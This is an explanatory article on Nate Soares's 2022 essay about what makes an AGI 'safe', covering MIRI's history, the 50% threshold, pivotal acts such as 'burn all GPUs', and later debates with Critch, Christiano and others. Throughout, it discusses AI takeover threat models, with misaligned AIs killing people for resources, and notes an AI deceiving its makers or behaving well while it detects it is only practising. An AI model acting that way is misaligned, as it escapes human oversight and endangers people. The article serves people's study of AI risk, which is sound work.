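# Nate Soares on what it means for an AGI to be "safe"

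## What did Soares write, and what was he responding to?

*What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022) is a short essay by Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who posted it under the forum name So8res. Soares deliberately sets a low bar for calling an artificial general intelligence safe. He also argues that "safety" is a poor name for what he and his colleagues are trying to achieve.

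An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can reason and act across most domains at or above human level. Soares means systems that can change the course of the world. Alignment is the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue what its makers intend. An AI that pursues something else is misaligned.

The essay appeared on 7 October 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Soares wrote it because he kept having to repeat the content in conversation, and he opened with a note that it was probably old news to most readers of those sites. The essay therefore leaves a lot unexplained, mostly MIRI's view of the world at the time.

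### Soares and MIRI in 2022

Soares worked as a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Our Team* page lists him as the primary author of most of the institute's technical agenda on "agent foundations", theoretical work on how an intelligent system reasons and makes decisions in a world that it is part of. Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director* for the Future of Life Institute, reported that he took over as executive director in May 2015, when Luke Muehlhauser left for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He held the job until 2023, when Malo Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. When MIRI announced that change, it said that Soares had for many years concentrated on high-level strategy and research while Bourgon ran much of the daily business. So although the essay is informal and gives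 only Soares's own views, he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had the most say over what MIRI thought.

MIRI was founded in 2000 with the opposite aim from the one it had in 2022. According to Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its founders, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Bourgon writes that MIRI would still consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

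By 2022 MIRI had little confidence in its own research. It had started a more engineering-heavy line of alignment work in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that this had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to Bourgon, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, arguing with other researchers and writing up its background views. The essay on safety dates from this period. Soares later recalled, in MIRI's leadership announcement, that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths.

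MIRI expected humanity to build AI systems smarter than humans soon, and it expected this to kill everyone unless something changed. Its main reason was that people knew far less about aligning such systems than the task would probably require, and MIRI thought most people in the field were not working on the central difficulty. Yudkowsky called the position "incredibly grim" in late 2021.

Soares had also put rough numbers on his pessimism, in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated in April 2021 that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%. One version of his estimate multiplies three probabilities together:

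- that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power over people works;
- that, if so, systems of this kind which do not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones which do but still look attractive to deploy;
- that, given both, the misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale.

Soares gave these three conditions probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Even this seemed a little low to him, partly because catastrophe could happen without all three conditions being met. His remaining hope came mostly from the possibility that AGI would arrive later than he expected. He described the figures as quick and dirty. A careful analyst sympathetic to the same worry had estimated the risk to be about fifteen times smaller.

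In a passage that a commenter quoted under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares attributed his pessimism less to the difficulty of alignment than to neglect, writing that "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits". The same commenter said that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic. To someone who believed the hard problems were being neglected, a vague word that let researchers mistake an easy problem for the hard one was more than an irritation.

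### The acute risk period and what comes after it

Five years earlier, MIRI had described what it took to be the hard problem, and the essay relies on two terms from that earlier thinking. The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could destroy the world by building a misaligned AGI. It doesn't end when one careful group builds a harmless AGI, since a less careful group can still build a misaligned one. A *pivotal act* is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, in this debate usually by using an AGI to stop anyone from building one that destroys the world. In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares describes such an act as deploying an AI so that no other AI can wipe out the planet, then handing control to some process that can be trusted with the future. People disagree sharply about whether anyone should attempt this.

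The fullest statement of how these pieces fit together comes from an unlikely place, a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017), in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, started from the outcome it wanted and worked backwards, asking at each stage for the likeliest way that stage could come about. In the order in which the events would happen, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading researchers steer towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align relatively easily.
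2. A responsible project gains a technical lead large enough to let it spend substantial time on safety, and it understands in some detail how its system solves problems.
3. The project builds a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
4. The system automates a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks, and the resulting technology ends the acute risk period.
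5. A stable period follows, in which people can improve their knowledge and judgement, and perhaps solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous systems.
6. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.

The larger decisions come last because MIRI thought that very little could yet be said with confidence about what a good long-term future looks like. Anyone who rushed to lock in a particular version would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out. Time pressure would make this worse, so the immediate danger had to end first. The AGI in the third step is minimal because MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and expected every additional capability to make it substantially harder.

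MIRI called this its "mainline" success scenario, and it assigned some probability to other routes. In 2017, it did not believe that any existing project met all of its conditions, which included tight security, trustworthy command and a heavy priority on alignment. MIRI's own research addressed only the first step in the list.

In a note added to the appeal, MIRI warned readers not to take "minimal aligned AGI" as "*minimally* aligned AGI". "Minimal" describes what the system can do, not how much alignment work developers should do. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague of Soares, explained that the intended view was for developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also hold its capabilities to the bare minimum. The correction is also useful to readers of the 2022 essay, who could misread its 50% threshold in a very similar way.

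### The essay's claims

Soares begins with terminology. He usually says that he cares about AI "alignment" rather than "safety", although he thinks "alignment" is losing its meaning too. Other people still introduce him as an AI safety researcher. He objects that this label treats one part of the problem as the whole. He also objects that it leads people to mistakenly think that humanity wins if somebody builds an AGI that is safe but useless, or that safety means never taking a risk.

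Soares then adopts Yudkowsky's definition of "safe", quoting at length from the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AGI is safe in this sense if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance that it kills more than a billion people.

Soares's definition doesn't require certainty or proof. He doubts that anyone will be able to prove much about the AI systems that matter, and he thinks pushing for proofs is unproductive. He adds that people are wrong to think proof was ever a key part of MIRI's strategy. The mistake is understandable given MIRI's theoretical work, and MIRI did set a demanding standard. In a 2017 appeal, it asked developers to be able to "explicitly state and check all of the basic assumptions" behind their case that a system is aligned. That standard requires understanding, but developers could meet it without a mathematical guarantee about how the system will behave.

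Soares then compares making an AGI safe to building a probabilistic circuit, which uses random bits and so may give the right answer on some runs and the wrong one on others. He suggests that once somebody has a circuit that is right 51% of the time, raising its success rate much further is probably not hard. He thinks AGI safety is a bit like this, in that the hard part is reaching even odds, and large improvements should come easily afterwards.

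In his view, the comparison holds only for an AGI that can do something important. If a developer can deploy an AGI that falls below the threshold, the developer has most likely kept it too weak to be of much use. If the same AGI could also end the acute risk period, the developer has probably solved most of the alignment problem. This is why Soares includes the condition that the system be useful for pivotal acts. He points out that people can already build AI that will not destroy the world, and that the hard part is to build something "safe and relevant".

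Soares's second complaint about the word "safety" is that people who use it often endorse the precautionary principle, which he dismisses as "nonsense". The principle is a family of rules for acting under uncertainty about serious harm. Under weak versions, people should not wait for certainty before taking protective measures, while under strong ones they should not act until somebody has shown that it is safe. He objects to refusing every risk "even when the benefits clearly dominate", which at most describes the strong versions. He observes that ordinary engineers do not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else.

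Soares wants humanity to use AI to bring about a long-term future close to as good as it could be, without killing everyone along the way. He considers it critically important to build superintelligence eventually, because how well humanity uses the universe's vast resources will depend on how much good thinking goes into the question. This goal is the last step of the 2017 sequence, and an AGI that merely does no harm leaves the world several steps short of it.

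Despite his remark about precaution, Soares writes that he expects humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AGI and that nobody is anywhere near knowing how to avoid it. He therefore supports researchers doing and publishing less work on making AI more capable, in the hope of gaining time for alignment.

Soares concludes that people should drop the label "AI safety" if it leads them to confuse a proxy goal with the real one, or if it lets researchers swap the hard problem for the much easier one of building a harmless system that someone can argue counts as an AGI. The hard problem is to build an AGI that ends the acute risk period without itself causing a disaster, so that humanity gains time to make the future go well.

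Under Soares's definition, an AGI with a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, about one in eight of everyone alive in 2022, would still count as safe. That risk is not low in any ordinary sense, since the expected death toll would be above 500 million. Soares does not propose that anyone should settle for such a system. He draws the line there because he claims that a developer who could reduce the risk to 50% could easily reduce it much further.

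## Why a 50% chance of a billion deaths, and does the argument hold?

Both numbers in Soares's definition come from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. In preliminary point −2, Yudkowsky answered people who thought he was asking for perfection. If somebody could get a powerful AGI to carry out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, he wrote, "I'll take it". He added that anyone who got the risk of extinction below near-certainty could probably bring it under 5% "with only slightly more effort".

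Soares quotes point −2 at length but replaces these sentences with an ellipsis. Readers of the essay therefore see a threshold followed by a quotation that contains neither the 50% nor the billion, and they never see the 5%. The 5% matters because it explains the 50%. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI built with the techniques of 2022 would kill everyone with a probability close to 1, and that nearly all the work lay in lowering that probability.

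Taken literally, the definition gives strange results. An AGI that was certain to kill 900 million people would count as safe, because it would kill fewer than a billion. So would an AGI that took permanent control of the world and left everybody alive, since only deaths count. An AGI with a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people would pass, while one with a 51% chance of killing 1.1 billion would fail, although the first has an expected death toll about seven times higher.

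Soares uses the threshold only to mark how much of the problem somebody has solved, but some readers missed this. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Soares would really be okay with releasing an AI that had a 25% chance of killing over a billion people and a 50% chance of killing at least hundreds of millions, or whether he meant that getting from there to an AI that caused very few deaths would be much easier. Someone replied that he explicitly meant the second, and quoted the essay as evidence. Another commenter doubted that Soares or Yudkowsky would release such a system, and defended the low bar on different grounds, arguing that if extinction is the default, a 50% chance of losing "only" a billion people would be a big improvement.

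These two defences have different consequences. If the rest of the risk is easy to remove, nobody has to decide whether to deploy an AGI with a 50% chance of causing a billion deaths. If it isn't, a developer might be unable to get the risk any lower, and the comparison with near-certain extinction becomes an argument for deploying it.

### What the circuit comparison can support

Soares gives only one argument in the essay that the rest is easy, a comparison with a probabilistic circuit. Suppose a circuit answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time and draws fresh random bits on every run. Running it many times and taking the majority answer improves on 51%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, limits the chance that the majority is wrong after *n* runs to at most exp(−2*n* × 0.01²), where 0.01 is the circuit's margin over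 even odds. This falls below 1% after about 23,000 runs. The normal approximation, which is less cautious, gives about 13,500. A computer can easily do either number of runs, so a circuit that is right slightly more than half the time is nearly as useful as a reliable one.

The calculation requires the runs to be independent. If a wiring fault produces the same wrong answer every time, all 23,000 runs will be wrong. Copies of one AGI would share its flaws in the same way, and so to some extent would different AGIs trained by the same method.

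Taking a majority vote among thousands of answers also helps only if somebody survives the wrong ones, so it can't make up for a deployment that kills everyone. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said that developers learn something when an alignment idea fails in the laboratory and the AI stays contained, but that they don't get another try if the idea fails on an AI able to take control of the world's resources.

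So the comparison has to be about knowledge rather than repetition. Someone who can build a circuit that beats chance probably understands the problem well enough to build a better one. On this reading, the circuit illustrates Soares's claim but gives little independent reason to believe it.

Whether the claim is true depends on what causes the remaining risk. Suppose first, using illustrative figures, that a single flaw causes nearly all of a 50% risk. For example, the developers might be unable to tell whether their system has learned the goal they intended or another goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. One discovery could then cut the risk to a few per cent, and Soares would be right.

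Now suppose the system has ten independent flaws, each with a 7% chance of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Removing one flaw lowers it only to 48%, and removing nine still leaves 7%. To reach 5% by working on all ten equally, the developers have to cut the risk from each flaw about fourteenfold, from 7% to about 0.5%, which takes much more than slightly more effort.

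*AGI Ruin* contains support for both pictures. Yudkowsky expected many separate problems, as in the example of the ten flaws, and estimated very roughly that half of them would show up only after AIs had started to deceive their makers. But he also imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work robustly, and thought that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A few cures could each fix many flaws. For example, a reliable way to read an AI's reasoning might reduce all ten risks at once. The claim that developers who can reach 50% can easily reach 5% is plausible if such cures exist and developers need them to reach 50%. Soares doesn't argue for either condition in the essay.

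### Whose probability is it?

If the 50% describes a state of knowledge, it has to be somebody's. On the day Soares's post appeared on the EA Forum, David Johnston asked in a comment whether the 50% belonged to a hypothetical person who knew as much as was practical about the AGI's consequences, to Soares, or to somebody else. Nobody replied to the comment, which also asked whether, if people in two parallel universes deployed such an AGI with minor random differences between them, there was only a 25% chance that both would kill more than a billion people.

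Johnston's second question separates two situations that look the same from the outside, and a LessWrong commenter gave an example of one. Training a neural network starts from random numbers, which a computer generates from a "seed". Half of all possible seeds might lead to an AGI that preserves all of humanity, and the other half to one that preserves nobody. Chance would then play a part in making the system, and two deployments from separately drawn seeds would both fail 25% of the time.

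In the other situation, the outcome depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a training method can instil the intended goals at all. Two deployments then succeed or fail together, with a 50% chance that both fail. In intermediate cases, the chance that both fail is 25% + 25% × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two outcomes. A single deployment has a 50% chance of failure in every case.

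The two problems have different remedies, though. Developers who face bad seeds and have a test that recognises a bad system can discard it and train another, needing two attempts on average. Repeating the same method doesn't help developers who are wrong about it. Yudkowsky's arguments in *AGI Ruin* mostly concern methods that fail for everyone who uses them, so Johnston's 25% would be far too low for the danger Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind.

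The passage that Soares quotes partly answers Johnston's first question. In it, Yudkowsky asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that the AGI will not kill everyone. A developer who feels 90% confident for bad reasons hasn't met the threshold. The number should be the confidence that good evidence would support.

Lowering a careful person's estimate of the chance of disaster from 50% to 5% takes almost two-thirds as much evidence as lowering it from Yudkowsky's "roughly 1" to 50%, if "roughly 1" means 99%. The first step requires evidence that is 99 times likelier if the AGI is safe than if it is not, and the second requires further evidence that is 19 times likelier. The comparison uses a logarithmic scale, on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Good evidence might still arrive all at once, but the arithmetic of probability gives no reason to expect that.

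### What could justify even 50% confidence?

Soares took up the question of evidence in another post the following month. He asked readers to imagine that they were about to launch an AGI and believed, with at least 50% confidence, that it would end the acute risk period in a good way. He then asked why they would believe this. The test is stricter than the one in the October essay, since an AGI that did nothing would fail it. Soares sorted the existing proposals into three rough groups and considered all of them doomed, though not equally.

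Under some proposals, the AGI only produces plans, and people review each plan before carrying it out. Soares objected that people can't evaluate a plan powerful enough to end the acute risk period. They might work out that a long string of data describes DNA for a protein factory, which is supposed to build a factory for microscopic machines, and still be unable to confirm that it does nothing else. A real plan would also branch depending on what happens along the way. It might begin with building a laboratory and running experiments, and every later step would depend on the results. Anyone who approves such a plan is trusting the AGI's later judgement, and so needs to know how the AGI thinks.

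Other developers might hope to understand the AGI's thinking directly, so that even if they don't know what it will do, they know how it arrived at its plan and that it never considered killing people. Soares doubted this because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and understand very little of what goes on inside. He also thought that powerful AIs would tend towards dangerous behaviour by default, whatever their goals, and that the field wasn't doing nearly enough to counter this. Still, he was least sure about dismissing this group, and he noticed that many researchers were focusing on this approach.

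Third, developers could gain confidence from a long record, having run the AGI on many similar tasks and trained out its mistakes before giving it one more of the same kind. Soares couldn't think of any pivotal act with versions that would be safe to practise on. He also expected that an AGI clever enough to perform a pivotal act would recognise when it was only practising, and would behave well until the task was real.

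Some researchers combined these approaches. One was Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and formerly of OpenAI. As Soares roughly understood it, Christiano's plan was to build the AGI's thinking out of small human-like steps and use experience with such steps to show that each works as intended. Soares did not expect the first AGIs to have a structure that allowed this. He also didn't see why steps that add up to a useful technology couldn't equally add up to a lethal one.

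The argument depends heavily on Soares's openly stated assumption that early AGIs will be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Many of his readers expected a slower and smoother transition, which Soares admitted he could not picture concretely and invited people to describe. If those readers are right, developers would see many intermediate systems do increasingly important work, and a long track record would be worth much more than he allowed.

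Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, asked Soares whether the improvement in behaviour from GPT-3 to GPT-5 should give people hope. Soares compared chatbots to early humans, who would have reproduced successfully whether they cared about passing on their genes or merely had drives that happened to produce children at the time. An observer couldn't have told which was true until birth control arrived much later. Soares said that chatbots would likewise be helpful whether or not their makers had succeeded in giving them good goals, so their helpfulness isn't evidence either way.

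This seems too strong. In the same conversation, Soares counted odd chatbot failures, such as encouraging users in a psychotic episode, as some evidence of drives that nobody wanted. If such failures support his view, then a decline in them must count against it at least a little. That decline may be very weak evidence if a capable AI can tell when it is being watched, as Soares argued in 2022.

Christiano has generally been more hopeful than Soares, but his recent view makes the threshold seem less absurdly low than the LessWrong commenter found it. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. But people could lose control without a billion deaths, and several approaches together might do better than one. Christiano himself hopes AIs will find the solution as they improve.

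### Would any survivors mean that alignment was solved?

The one-billion-death threshold depends on a separate claim by Yudkowsky, whom Soares quotes as writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". If that is right, either almost nobody dies or everybody does, so raising the threshold to five billion would make no difference.

Soares gave the reasoning in a later post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, which deals with an AI that is completely indifferent to people. More energy would let such an AI do more of whatever it is trying to do. It can get energy from living things, and if it also takes the sun's output, the Earth freezes. Leaving people alone is also risky for the AI, because they might build a second superintelligence. An AI that cared slightly about people might spare them, but Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care even slightly is almost as hard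 as the entire alignment problem.

Christiano disagreed in the comments. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that sparing them would delay its expansion by roughly a month. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on causes they barely care about, so even a very weak preference for keeping humans alive could be enough for an AI to spare them. He thought mass death was more likely to come from wars between AIs, or from a takeover by an AI too weak to win without killing people, than from indifference.

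Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. About 15 percentage points of this come from industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the rest comes from AIs that actively want people dead and from the takeover itself. In the other 75% of cases, about a third of humanity dies on average, so the expected share of people killed across all cases is about half.

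These are admittedly quick guesses, and they depend heavily on the notes' estimate of an 85% chance that the AIs have at least some small motivation to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else would reward them for it. One commenter found the reasoning sensible but could not put that chance above 10–15%.

If Christiano's figure is about right, the threshold has a serious problem. An AGI certain to seize the world would have roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, which is about Soares's threshold. It could also stop anyone else from building a rival, yet its makers might have solved none of the alignment problem. Deaths are a good measure of failure only if takeover nearly always means extinction. A definition that counted any seizure of power against people's wishes as failure would not depend on that assumption.

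Soares's reply to Christiano depended partly on what counts as survival. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build a version that better suited its other preferences, and he refused to count a facsimile of humanity as survivors. He made the same point to Greenberg with the example of wolves, which people cared about a bit and bred into dogs. He conceded that he hadn't thought about the matter much. He was also not highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity somewhere, perhaps in an alien zoo.

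The difference in counting explains only part of the disagreement. Redwood Research also counts people as dead if an AI drastically alters them without their consent, yet still estimates a 75% chance that some survive. Most of the disagreement is about what a misaligned AI would want, and nobody has observed one powerful enough to settle the question. Both men thought the answer made little difference to how much the risk matters. Christiano considered a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, while Soares cared most about the long-run future, which humanity would lose in any of these cases. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, so warnings of certain death need to be accurate. On that point, Christiano's estimate challenges the sentence Soares quoted.

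### What odds would Soares accept?

Soares has since said much more clearly what risks he would take in practice. In September 2025 he told Bateman that a city would close a bridge with a 25% chance of collapse and build a better one, whatever the benefits of keeping it open. He applied the same reasoning to AI, which some researchers give a 25% chance of killing everyone. Even if the other 75% were utopia, he said, "you don't roll those dice". He would therefore consider an AGI far too dangerous to deploy even at half the risk his 2022 definition allows.

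In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky answer the strongest reason for hurrying, which is that people are dying now of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. They reply that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the same people. They add that medical research can continue without superintelligence, with help from narrower AI, and that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. They still want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but they reject the idea that it has to be now or never.

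In October 2026, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares sees a greater than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left. Soares said this outcome was not inevitable. This second 50% figure is a forecast of what will happen, so it has no bearing on what risk he would choose to run.

Yudkowsky's "I'll take it" is harder to reconcile with the bridge analogy, but the two judgments assume different alternatives to deployment. In *AGI Ruin* he assumed that if the leading developer held back, five others would be able to destroy the world within two years, and that even an agreement among all the powerful ones would only delay this. A 50% risk is far better than near-certain extinction. By 2025 he and Soares had come to advocate an international halt and were comparing the gamble with that, which makes even a 25% risk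 reckless. Someone who accepts their estimates of the danger but thinks a halt is impossible could still defend deployment at odds that Soares now calls insane.

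## Why does safety count only if the AGI can perform a pivotal act?

Soares cares about a safe AGI only if it could also perform a pivotal act. The condition comes from *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky argues that safety alone is easy, since a sponge does nothing dangerous. But building a sponge does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later. Neither does building an AI that is harmless because it is weak, which is why Yudkowsky describes a tradeoff between safe and useful.

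Some invented figures show how little one developer's caution can achieve. Suppose the leader's system is perfectly safe, but each of the five rivals Yudkowsky expected to catch up within two years independently has a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Further work on the leader's own system doesn't change that figure. It falls only if somebody stops the other five or gets them to build safer systems too.

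Yudkowsky thought that stopping them would take a single very large action, and his usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. To do this, an AGI would have to design microscopic machines and release them into a complicated world to find and destroy every chip. He did not advocate this, and he thought it would be needlessly difficult to align an AGI to do it. He offered it as a "mild overestimate" of the power required, because he believed that every action that would work was too far outside what is politically acceptable. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, by asking how each would help to align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many clever-sounding ideas fail this test.

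Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI could not stop everyone else through some more modest action, since if such an action existed, people could take it today without AI. They can't, because they face opponents about as capable as themselves. They would therefore need an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do, and such an AI would not be weak enough to be harmless. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. He also doesn't expect developers to be able to give an AGI only the one ability they want, because any good method for driving red cars will also drive blue ones.

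The reply about weak actions is the least secure step. An AI no smarter than its makers could still be much faster and cheaper, and developers could run a great many copies, so it might finish in a month a job people could not finish in time. What people can do without AI also depends on politics, and opponents sometimes change their minds, though in 2022 Yudkowsky treated the opposition as more or less fixed.

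### A rock, a theorem-prover and fifty uploaded researchers

An online reference article on MIRI's use of the term "pivotal act" gives examples of what would and would not qualify. The weakest example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is absolutely safe but which nobody can use to save the world. The same is true of Google Maps, even though someone could argue that it helps alignment researchers drive to work faster.

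A less obvious failure is an AI that proves theorems inside an extremely secure box. People choose the theorems beforehand, and a computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This leaves the AI almost no way to influence its makers. It would also advance mathematics, which might help alignment research. Soares still doesn't count this as safety, because the race between developers would continue, though he allows that a reader might yet think of an extremely clever use for the AI.

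The article's example of success is an AI that can build molecular machines but doesn't model human minds in any detail. Its makers ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, then use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. In one day, each researcher would live through about 27 years. They would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail, but they could spend decades or centuries on it while almost no time passed outside.

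The article illustrates how large a change has to be with a deck of cards in which drawing a red ace means a good superintelligence and drawing a black ace means a lethal one. An action that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but would not be pivotal. The definition is strict to guard against people stretching the term. For example, a researcher could claim that studying unemployed truck drivers helps to prevent extinction, because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an arms race.

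The uploading example meets the definition without ending the acute risk period, since rivals could still build a lethal AGI while the fifty researchers worked. Soares treats meeting the definition and ending that period as the same condition. The example is also consistent with Yudkowsky's rule about weak actions, because an AI that can design molecular machines is dangerous whatever its makers ask it to do.

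A MIRI staff member said that, of all the actions that would end the acute risk period, a developer should pick the one that is easiest to align. That is probably the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which need not be the one that looks least dramatic. For instance, an AI that searches for strategies within only one field of engineering is less worrying than one that searches every field at once. Another commenter objected to recommending any of this to the companies then building advanced AI, because pivotal acts require very good judgement and the researchers there had shown they lacked it by doing that work.

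### Should one group do it alone?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, made the best-known case against such plans. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably cause it. But he rejected the conclusion that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed this, and others whose jokes about it were hard to tell from belief.

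Critch's main concern was the harm the plan would do long before anyone carried it out. A laboratory that meant to disable its competitors would have to hire people willing to break into other companies' property. They would distrust outsiders and eventually one another, and once they had a powerful technology they would feel pressure to use it quickly. Rivals would hear of the plan, if only from departing staff, and fear for their own safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Critch predicted these effects but did not document cases of them, though they are what one would expect of companies that believed a competitor was planning to sabotage them.

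Critch also thought the argument wrongly assumed that the developers must do everything themselves. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other startling capabilities, which it can show to influential people who had doubted they were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he didn't want AGI laboratories to do the planning.

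Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many institutions could share the work. In his example, the whole internet becomes much more secure and gains an "AI immune system", a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He quoted and agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak action would suffice, and took it as a reason why no single group should attempt a strong one.

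Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the example sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked about the world dictatorship that would run the pulse emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that "burn all GPUs" was meant "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter pointed out that a non-nuclear pulse weapon probably needs an explosive warhead, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile, possibly into China or Russia.

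This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that sharing the work makes it harmless. It does not answer Critch's point about fear and racing, since a publicly negotiated arrangement among states gives rivals less reason to panic than a secret plan in one laboratory. Critch did not claim that the states would manage to agree, and a commenter on his earlier post thought the real disagreement was over whether they would. The commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and that people who favour one group acting alone mostly know the drawbacks but do not believe that anyone can persuade the United Nations to care.

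### O'Gara and Bensinger on the EA Forum

The dispute resurfaced in the comments on Soares's essay the day it appeared on the EA Forum. Aidan O'Gara cited Critch and wrote that building an AI to carry out a pivotal act was not a good plan. He thought of safety as several layers of protection, including monitoring, alignment, careful deployment and robustness to attacks and unusual situations. Together they made safety "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes" rather than a single system that leaves the world intact.

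Rob Bensinger replied eight days later and agreed with part of O'Gara's argument. He wrote that a successful pivotal act would need all of those layers, and that an act that merely delayed disaster would have failed, so controls on AGI would have to continue indefinitely. In response to the complaint that everyone else would have no say, he compared the situation to a burning building, where people should put out the fire first and ask for everyone's views afterwards. He applied this reasoning only to preventing something from killing all humans in the near future, not to other urgent goods such as curing cancer.

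Bensinger then asked O'Gara for an alternative. Computing power keeps getting more plentiful and training methods more efficient, so eventually, he argued, a person will be able to train a world-destroying AGI on an ordinary home computer. He asked what the most likely way was for people to prevent that, or for things to go well if they didn't. If O'Gara thought such training would never be possible, however far technology advanced, Bensinger encouraged him to say so.

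O'Gara acknowledged that his first comment had offered no alternative, then set one out. He expected governments and companies to keep a large lead over individuals. They would not have to prevent every home-made AGI, because their stronger systems could contain such AGIs by denying them resources and exposing their plans. This would work best if an AI needs resources and allies, not just intelligence, to take over the world.

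He also thought governments could be competent, noting that only eight countries, by his count, had nuclear weapons and that the United States had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China. He admitted that gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, was a strong counterexample. His plan was to solve the technical problems, convince the leading companies and policymakers to adopt the solutions, and get everyone else to comply by limiting computing power and monitoring large projects. He expected AGI to arrive later than Bensinger did, with more developers close to the lead.

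O'Gara said he would be much more open to dramatic pivotal acts if a laboratory invented a single AGI that could destroy the world relatively soon. He found Bensinger's suggestion to Critch, which involved running emulated human brains, much more reasonable than burning GPUs. But he doubted that it would be available in time, because emulating a brain would probably require experiments on real ones. Much of his dislike of the term "pivotal act" came from the image of one coercive act that makes everybody safe forever.

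O'Gara's answer to the home-computer question works only if defenders can act before the damage is done. A large lead does not help much against an AI that releases a pathogen on its first day. His plan also relies on strong AIs that their owners can trust, and he assumed for the sake of discussion that somebody had solved technical alignment. So he kept more of Soares's condition than he seemed to, because his guardians still have to be both safe and powerful enough to make a difference, even though they never do anything sudden.

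In a separate thread, Bensinger listed three ways he saw to stop AGI from spreading. People could limit its spread with existing technology, for example through a permanent worldwide ban on GPUs outside one central project. They could use early AGI to limit it, or develop another technology for that purpose, such as brain emulation. He found the last two options promising. The ban "seems impossible to me", he wrote, although more modest coordination might buy researchers a little time.

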